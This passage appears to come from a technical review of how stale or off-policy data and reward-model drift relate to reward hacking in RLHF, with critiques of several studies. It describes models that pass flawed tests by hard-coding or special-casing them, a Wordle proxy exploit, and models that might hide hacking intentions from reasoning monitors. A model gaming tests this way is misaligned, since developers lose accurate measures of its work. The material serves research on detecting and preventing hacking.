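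It is unclear how much of the gain comes from importance weighting. In a single-seed test on summaries, PPO won 59.6% of comparisons and the full method with two refits won 71.7%. Changing only the reference for the KL penalty, while keeping the original reward model, reached 67.5%. The remaining 4.2 points could come from the weights or just from refitting the reward model, since no test included a refit with equal weights.

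Strengthening the weights with a larger exponent did not clearly help either. With one refit, exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%. At 0.03, a weight of $e^{40}$ becomes 3.3, so the correction was no longer negligible, but the win rate was slightly lower than at 0.001.

The best support for the theory comes from a toy problem in which the policy picks a point on a plane. Ackermann and colleagues used the full importance weights and a reward model with only four hidden units. The original reward model quickly became less accurate on the policy's choices as the policy moved. When they refitted the reward model, the policy came close to the optimum, while ordinary PPO stopped improving early.

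### Accuracy on the policy's own outputs

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy separately on the policy's own outputs (on-policy accuracy) and on outputs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset (off-policy accuracy). They also measured reward variance, or how widely scores vary across the policy's likely outputs.

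Reward variance matters because a policy learns from differences between scores. Rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 rank three answers in the same order as rewards of 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51, but the second set gives the policy almost nothing to learn from. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the variance. The second set's variance is 2,500 times smaller, so this minimum time is about 14 times longer.

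The experiment to test this used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model as the policy and another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. Five reward models were trained on different mixtures of off-policy outputs and on-policy outputs, which came from the policy before reinforcement learning. A sixth compressed the true reward's scores without changing their order.

| Prompts paired with the policy's own outputs | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
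|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback had the highest off-policy accuracy of the five, but its accuracy on the policy's own outputs was little better than chance. Razin and colleagues found that such models were poor at training policies and tended to cause reward hacking. The proxy reward kept rising, while the true reward levelled off early and sometimes fell.

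After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with on-policy accuracy and −0.51 with off-policy accuracy. An average of variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

The negative figure for on-policy accuracy depends heavily on the compressed reward, which is perfectly accurate but slow to learn from by design, so it does not mean that accuracy is harmful. Among the other five, on-policy accuracy and reward variance rise together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. A further test with public reward models showed that variance alone is not enough. The model with the highest variance produced the largest gain in proxy reward for every policy, but it was inaccurate and did not produce the largest gain in true reward.

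These results support the idea that a reward model needs data from the policy it will score. They are less direct evidence that a reward model becomes less reliable as the policy changes, because the reward models that gave poor training results had been trained on a different dataset, not on outputs from an earlier version of the same policy.

### Collecting new labels during training

The most direct remedy is to sample answers from the current policy, label them and refit the reward model. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) describes work from 2022 in which researchers trained a new reward model on human-labelled answers from the best policy so far. This gives the reward model current data without importance weights, but each round requires more human labelling.

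In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), a stronger reward model replaced the human labellers. Over-optimisation decreased over successive rounds but never disappeared, and the improvement began to level off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the base policy was the most robust choice, although it left less room for optimisation.

Labels are easier to collect when a program can check whether the model succeeded. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on household tasks in a text game. A reward model trained on the outcomes of fresh rollouts estimated the chance of success after each action. Success on unfamiliar tasks rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, 85.8% and 88.1% over three rounds. Within each round, success levelled off as the policy began to exploit the reward model's errors on cases outside its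 training data, and refitting the reward model let the policy improve again.

Hacking still occurred when the reward model was fitted to too little recent data. With a reward model fitted to 10,000 rollouts, success fell from 82% to 70% late in training while the learned reward kept rising. Choudhury also trained several reward models on different parts of the data, hoping that disagreement between them would reveal the hacking, but all their scores rose.

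Relabelling can even reinforce errors. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, point out that the policy's outputs become the data for the next reward model. If $\phi^*(\theta)$ stands for the reward model's parameters after refitting to a policy with weights $\theta$, the full gradient of the policy's objective $J$ has two parts:

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial J}{\partial\phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}$$

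Standard training uses only the first part, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second part accounts for how the policy's current outputs will change later rewards. According to Gauthier and colleagues, including it would discourage outputs that the reward model currently overrates. Without it, the policy can keep exploiting an error while its outputs make the reward model less accurate. In their small experiments, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward.

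The example with three lengths shows how a simple reward model can keep the policy from settling on the best length. Relabelling 60-word answers reverses the sign of $\theta$, which could send the policy back to 20 words. The next round would reverse the sign again, and the policy would pass the best length each time.

Gauthier and colleagues add a penalty that approximates the missing part. This penalty prevented the failure with a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Their theory assumes that the reward model's loss has a single minimum, which is not generally true of neural networks.

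### Reading the policy's internal states

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents R2M, a method that updates the reward model at every training step without new human labels. R2M gives the reward model the policy's hidden states, the numbers that the policy's last layer computes for each token. A small added module extracts information from these states and mixes it into the reward model's own representation of the answer, giving this information more weight as training proceeds. R2M trains only this module and the reward model's final scoring layer.

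For each prompt, R2M treats the highest-scoring answer as the winner and the lowest-scoring one as the loser. It trains on this pair with the Bradley–Terry loss, plus a term that spreads out the scores within the group.

Adding R2M to RLOO, a relative of GRPO, raised an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's length-adjusted win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 from 28.4% to 34.5%. Updating only the scoring layer, without hidden states, gave 31.0%. Replacing the hidden states with random noise gave 25.4%, so the states carried useful information. On summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. Huang and colleagues call the extra computing requirements negligible, but they show them only in charts.

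R2M's main weakness is that its labels come from the reward model itself. If an exploit gets the highest score in a group, the update reinforces the mistake. Huang and colleagues found that the reward model's accuracy on UltraFeedback rose from 72.3% to between 77.4% and 78.6%, but high accuracy on that dataset did not make the reward models in experiments by Razin and colleagues effective for training policies. Labelling the current policy's outputs costs more, but it is the only one of the three remedies that adds new information about what people prefer.

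### What verifiable rewards change

A program that checks a final answer or runs tests is not fitted to any policy's outputs, so its accuracy on a given answer does not depend on which policy wrote it. Verifiable rewards therefore avoid the reward hacking that arises when a policy's outputs no longer resemble the old comparisons used to fit a reward model.

Verifiable rewards can still be wrong if the program that computes them has errors. A test suite that accepts hard-coded outputs does so throughout training, but the policy may start producing them only after many updates. The developer has to repair the tests, since there are no old comparisons to reweight. The problem of old comparisons can return if the developer adds a learned reward to a verifiable task. In Choudhury's experiment, the game recorded success correctly, but the policy still exploited the learned scores for individual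 actions.

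## What experiments show about stale data and reward hacking

To test whether stale data worsens reward hacking, an experiment has to vary the staleness and keep the reward fixed, because otherwise the reward could explain any difference. It also has to measure the true reward, since the proxy score can rise whether the model is improving or hacking. Few published experiments do both. The most direct is the summarisation study by Noukhovitch and colleagues, which tested lags much longer than the single-update lag in their asynchronous runs.

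### One curve for fresh and stale summaries

The policy was a 410-million-parameter Pythia model trained to summarise Reddit posts. A reward model of the same size supplied the proxy reward, and a 6.7-billion-parameter "gold" model supplied the true reward. Every run made 256 updates on 512 summaries each, or about 131,000 summaries in total. The runs differed in $N$, the number of mini-batches that the policy wrote before it trained on them. With $N=1$, all the data were fresh, while with $N=64$ the policy wrote new summaries only four times, and the average update used data 31.5 updates old.

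The true reward was the win rate, the share of the policy's summaries that the gold model preferred to human-written ones. PPO's win rate fell as $N$ rose, although $N=1$ and $N=2$ gave similar results. Noukhovitch and colleagues also plotted the win rate against drift, the policy's distance from the model before reinforcement learning. The runs for all values of $N$ followed roughly the same curve. Stale runs took longer to reach a given drift, but their win rate at that drift was about the same as that of fresh runs.

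In this test, staleness slowed training but didn't worsen the trade-off between quality and drift. If stale updates had pushed the policy towards summaries that scored well only on the proxy, the stale runs should have drifted without improving and fallen below the curve.

PPO's clip may account for some of the slowing, because it removes more tokens as the data get older. The result may not apply to methods without a clip, which might drift faster on the same data.

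Online DPO was more robust to stale data than PPO. It samples two summaries from the policy, uses the reward model to pick the better one and applies the DPO loss to the pair. PPO was best on fresh data, but at $N=64$ only online DPO still learned a reasonable amount. To check whether the second sample explained this, Noukhovitch and colleagues fine-tuned a policy on the better of two summaries. That policy was not very robust to stale data, which suggests that online DPO benefits from contrasting a good answer with a bad one.

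Noukhovitch and colleagues also varied the size of the models under online DPO. Larger policies tolerated stale data better. Even at $N=64$, the policy with 2.8 billion parameters ended close to the best combination of win rate and drift. Policies trained with larger reward models reached the same win rate with less drift, which the researchers interpret as less over-optimisation, but their training was no less sensitive to staleness. At $N=64$, the smallest reward model gave the highest win rate. This suggests that errors in the reward and the age of the data are largely separate problems, at least for summaries.

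### What the shared curve can hide

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how the true reward changes with drift. They trained policies against reward models of many sizes and scored the results with a larger gold model. For reinforcement learning, they found that the true reward roughly followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$$

where $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the policy before reinforcement learning, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, the true reward peaks at 1.36 when $d$ is 2.7 and is back at zero when $d$ is 7.4.

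If a stale run and a fresh run differ only in how fast they move along this curve, comparing them after the same number of updates can make stale data look either helpful or harmful. Suppose the stale run has reached $d=2$ and the fresh one $d=5$. The stale run has a true reward of 1.31 and the fresh run only 0.98, so stale data seem to protect against over-optimisation. Earlier in training, with the stale run at $d=1$ and the fresh one at $d=2$, the true rewards are 1.00 and 1.31, so stale data seem harmful.

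In the summarisation experiment, the fresh PPO run had the highest win rate and probably also drifted furthest, so the runs seem to have stayed mostly on the rising part of the curve. A separate question, and a more important one for reward hacking, is whether stale and fresh runs would also decline together after the peak.

The shared curve also omits the proxy reward. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given drift without raising the true reward. Two runs with the same drift and true reward can therefore differ greatly in proxy reward, and so in the gap between proxy and true reward. Comparing the runs at equal proxy reward instead of equal drift would reveal this difference.

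The measure of drift is approximate too. Noukhovitch and colleagues used the original model's perplexity on the new policy's summaries, which is higher when the original model assigns them lower probability. KL divergence also depends on how varied the new policy's outputs are. Suppose the original model chose between two summaries with equal probability. The perplexity is 2 whether the new policy still does so or always writes the first summary, but the divergence is 0 in the first case and 0.69 nats in the second. If stale training made the summaries less varied, perplexity could miss that part of the drift.

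The experiment tested one kind of reward hacking, in which a small policy gradually over-optimises a learned reward model. A policy writing summaries has no equivalent of altering a test file, where one discovery can raise the proxy reward from 0 to 1. The experiment also did not test the arguments about selective replay and outdated scores, because the trainer did not favour high-scoring summaries when choosing its data and the reward model stayed the same throughout.

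### Why fixed datasets behave differently

Offline preference training is the extreme case of training on stale data. The developer collects pairs of answers once, often from other models, and the policy trains on them without generating new ones. In 2024, Tang and colleagues found that online training, in which the policy keeps generating answers for a preference model to judge, produced better policies at equal KL divergence from the original model. In the same year, Rafailov and colleagues showed that DPO and two related offline methods over-optimise in much the same way as ordinary reinforcement learning, although they use no separate reward model. Quality often began to fall before the policy had completed one pass through the dataset.

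Tang and colleagues found that offline training did worse at equal drift, which seems to conflict with the shared curve. But a fixed dataset differs from even a very long lag, because the policy can keep moving further from the data until the run ends. A maximum lag of eight updates keeps the policy within eight updates of the version that generated its data.

With a short lag, the scorer also evaluates new behaviour soon after it appears. If a policy begins to pad its summaries at update 100 and the lag is eight updates, padded summaries enter the training data by about update 108. A reward that penalises padding can then correct the habit. A fixed dataset never contains the new summaries, so it provides no scores for them that could correct the padding. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe the same limit for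 learning from recorded demonstrations, where a policy that cannot interact further has no way to explore behaviour missing from the data.

This feedback helps only if the reward is accurate for the new behaviour. If the proxy reward overrates padding, training on fresh data reinforces padding sooner. Offline training can therefore fail because it doesn't score the policy's new outputs, and online training can fail because the proxy scores them wrongly.

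In the summarisation experiment, training would have been fully offline at $N=256$, because the original model would have written every summary. Noukhovitch and colleagues tested lags only up to $N=64$, where the data was still refreshed three times. The trade-off may get worse somewhere between $N=64$ and $N=256$. The offline results may also differ because other models wrote the answers or because the algorithms were different, so they are weak evidence about a lag of a few updates.

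### Newer tests of lag

Several experiments from 2026 vary the lag and keep the reward fixed, but they measure accuracy or stability and do not count exploits. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) introduces GGPO, a method that uses no importance weights relative to the behaviour policy. In its test on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the sampler copied the trainer's weights every 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 updates. Accuracy stayed between 46.32% and 46.64%, even though the trainer's policy moved further from the sampler's at longer intervals. The sampler still caught up regularly in these runs, and the paper tests training on a single fixed pool of answers separately.

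Xu and colleagues tested lags of up to 32 updates and counted a run as collapsed only if training reward and validation accuracy both dropped abruptly and did not recover. A run with reward hacking would not meet that definition because its training reward would stay high. The slower early learning in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* is consistent with the slower progress of the stale summarisation runs.

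All three experiments used maths problems with known answers. A policy has few ways to get a correct final answer without solving the problem, so the proxy reward stays close to the true reward. Stable accuracy at a lag of 128 is good evidence that a model can still learn maths from stale data, but very weak evidence about whether stale data leads to hacking. No published experiment appears to vary the lag on a task with a known exploit and count how often the model uses it.

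### Conservative training on old preferences

Many developers first train a policy on old preference data and then continue with reinforcement learning. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that a cautious first stage makes the second less safe. Developers often assume the reverse, because a policy that stays close to familiar outputs should find fewer errors in the reward model.

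One study trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DPO on UltraFeedback, comparing three values of $\beta$, the coefficient that controls how strongly the policy stays close to its starting point. It then trained each version on grade-school maths prompts, using the average score from three small reward models as the proxy reward. The true reward was accuracy on the final answers.

| Conservatism ($\beta$) | Hacking damage | Disagreement between the reward models |
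|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

The study measures true reward but does not vary staleness, since every policy wrote fresh answers in the second stage. It is relevant here mainly as weak evidence that staying close to old data is not necessarily safe.

The second stage also used $\beta$ to set the strength of a penalty for moving away from the DPO version. For the same measured movement, the penalty was almost eight times as strong at the highest $\beta$ as at the lowest. Changing $\beta$ therefore changed both stages, and either could have caused the damage.

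The measure of damage is also hard to interpret. At each step, Sahoo and colleagues divided the proxy reward and the true reward by their initial sizes, then subtracted the scaled true reward from the scaled proxy reward. They summed only the positive differences over the run. Most of the differences were negative, meaning that the true reward had grown more than the proxy relative to its starting value. They describe the negative values as a sign that the proxy overestimates performance, but an overestimate would make the differences positive.

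At the lowest $\beta$, the difference fell as far as −3 million, probably because the initial accuracy was exactly zero. The formula divides by the initial accuracy plus a constant of about 0.00000012, so a later accuracy of 36% would become a relative true reward of 3 million. Any step on which the model solved some problems would then have a huge negative difference and add nothing to the damage. If the initial accuracy was zero, the low damage at the lowest $\beta$ comes largely from how the formula scales accuracy.

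The proposed mechanism also has problems. In the conclusion, Sahoo and colleagues write that conservative training makes the outputs less varied and so pushes them away from the reward models' training data. But in their measurements, the outputs moved slightly closer to those data as $\beta$ increased, with the average distance falling from about 0.175 to 0.163, and they describe the outputs as closer in the abstract. Before reinforcement learning, the outputs of all three policies were about equally varied, with an entropy of 0.81 to 0.82. Sahoo and colleagues also state in their theory that a higher $\beta$ cannot increase entropy, but their proof in the appendix shows that it cannot decrease entropy.

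Three levels are also too few to establish a trend. Three unrelated numbers have a one-in-six chance of being in increasing order, so a perfect rank correlation is weak evidence. Sahoo and colleagues fitted a curve with three parameters to the three points and used it to recommend a maximum $\beta$ of 1.082. They acknowledge that such a curve fits exactly by construction and that their finding needs tests with more values and other models.

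### Honest answers written under a different prompt

Data can be off-policy even when the same weights generated it, if the prompt was different. For example, a model told to cheat writes different text than it would without that instruction. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal et al., 2025) tested what happens when the instruction is included during generation but removed for training.

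Azarbal and colleagues sampled ten solutions per programming problem from GPT-4o-mini, under a system prompt that encouraged hacking. The problems included an incorrect test, which a solution could pass by treating the test's input as a special case. They selected honest solutions and filtered out any remaining hacks, which left 146 examples. They then trained models to imitate these examples without the system prompt.

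Although every example was honest, the training made GPT-4o hack more often. Azarbal and colleagues stress that this can happen even when the training and test problems come from the same distribution. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, hacked less after the training. But all the models hacked more than they did after standard training, which kept the prompt. One commenter objected to this comparison because standard training may teach a model to hack only when a prompt asks for it.

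The reasoning before the honest solutions may explain these results. It mentioned a test case in half of the examples, stated an intention to pass the tests in 32%, and identified the incorrect test in 20%. Imitating these examples without the prompt may teach a model to think about the tests on its own. That would make hacking more likely in a model that rarely hacked before, but in one that hacked often, the honest endings may have the larger effect. Training on the solutions without the reasoning would test this explanation more directly, but Azarbal and colleagues had not yet done so.

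Mislabelled hacks probably did not cause the effect. A language model judged which solutions were hacks, and the researchers then read many of the examples and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed. They also saw the effect in a multiple-choice version of the task, in which the model picked one of two programs and no judge was needed.

This experiment measures hacking directly and changes the behaviour policy, but it does not vary staleness, and it uses imitation instead of reinforcement learning. The closest equivalent with stale data would be to take a policy whose reasoning no longer mentions exploits and train it on its older honest rollouts that still do. This might bring such reasoning back even if the reward labels every outcome correctly, but nobody seems to have tested it.

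### Looking for hacking in the importance weights

A fall in the effective sample size shows that the policy has moved away from its data. If hacking changed the importance weights in a recognisable way, a trainer could detect the hacking from old rollouts alone. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, an exploratory blog post, tests this idea on a word-guessing game with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

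In Wordle, a green tile marks a letter in the right place and a yellow tile marks a letter that belongs elsewhere in the word. The experiment used a flawed proxy that rewarded yellow tiles more than green ones. The true reward was higher for solving the word in fewer guesses.

Seven attempts at reinforcement learning did not produce a policy that kept hacking its reward, even though the proxy was made progressively easier to exploit and the last attempt removed the KL penalty. In the sixth attempt, the policy briefly prolonged its games to an average of six guesses to collect more yellow tiles, but by the end of training it was solving them in fewer than four. A flawed reward may therefore not produce enough hacking to compare fresh and stale data. Training the model to imitate a program that collected yellow tiles eventually produced hackers.

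One of these reward-hacking models would have looked like an improvement on a dashboard that showed only solve rate and proxy reward. It solved 64.5% of games, up from 53.0% for the model it started from, and its proxy reward rose from 0.390 to 0.527. But it took so many guesses that its true reward fell from 0.245 to 0.207.

The author logged 2,000 games played by a normal policy, which chose a random word 15% of the time, and calculated the importance weights of other policies on those games. The table gives each policy's effective sample size as a share of the 2,000 games. The last column shows how many of the policy's own guesses were words that the normal policy would rarely choose except at random.

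| Policy | Effective sample size | Share of unusual guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Normal policy with slightly different training | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| Trained on the flawed proxy but did not hack | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Much better solver | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Worse on both rewards | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Three hackers | 0.00 | 0.15–0.16 |
| Imitated the exploit, true reward unchanged | 0.00 | 0.12 |

The warning threshold of 0.05 was set before the tests. The effective sample size fell below this threshold for all three hackers but also for the much better solver, so this measure cannot distinguish hacking from a large improvement. The share of unusual guesses separated the hackers from that solver better. But it was also high for the policy whose true reward had not changed, so it may detect unfamiliar words more than harmful behaviour. A hacker that used familiar words would probably go undetected.

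In a stricter test, the author compared one reward-hacking policy with a harmless policy whose importance weights had a similar variance. A useful warning measure should track the gap between proxy and true reward more closely than it tracks the policy's distance from the logged data. None of the six measures did. The effective sample size came close, but that result is doubtful because the author had to estimate the reward-hacking policy's gap from the same degenerate weights.

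The study used one small model, one flawed proxy and one random seed, and the reward-hacking policies learned by imitation. Its negative result is still plausible for larger systems, because importance weights compare probabilities and contain no information about the true reward. Developers need some other check on behaviour to find hacks.

### Removing the reward for hacked rollouts

The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes such a check in a large asynchronous system. When a programming solution passed its tests, a second model examined the code for signs of hacking. If it found a hack, Reflection set the rollout's correctness score to zero but kept its length penalty, so the hack earned the same reward as a failed attempt of equal length.

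Keeping the length penalty on hacks matters because GRPO compares attempts within a group. Suppose seven of eight attempts fail without hacking, each with a length penalty of 0.1, and the eighth is a hack of the same length. If the hack's total reward were set to zero, it would still be higher than the other seven, which are −0.1. GRPO's usual scaling would then give the hack an advantage of 2.65, as if it were the group's only success. If the hack keeps its penalty, all eight rewards are −0.1 and the group produces no update.

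If some honest attempts succeed, the hack receives a negative advantage and training discourages it. If the model cannot solve the problem honestly, the judge stops training from rewarding the hack but does not cause training to discourage it. This is another reason to remove impossible tasks, which Reflection also tried to do.

Reflection also took precautions that do not depend on the judge. It ran the tests in a separate environment, so that changes to the model's workspace could not affect them directly, and deleted later versions of the code that might reveal the solution. It monitored the model's reasoning for signs that it intended to hack, but did not train against those signs. Training against them could teach the model to hide its intentions while still hacking.

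The judge's instructions changed during the run as new hacks appeared, so some rollouts may have had outdated scores. This probably affected few rollouts, because the average token was only five policy versions old when the trainer used it.

Beam's run shows that developers can combine a judge for reward hacking with stale data at large scale. It does not show whether staleness made the model hack more or less, because the whole run was asynchronous and there was no comparison run on fresh data.
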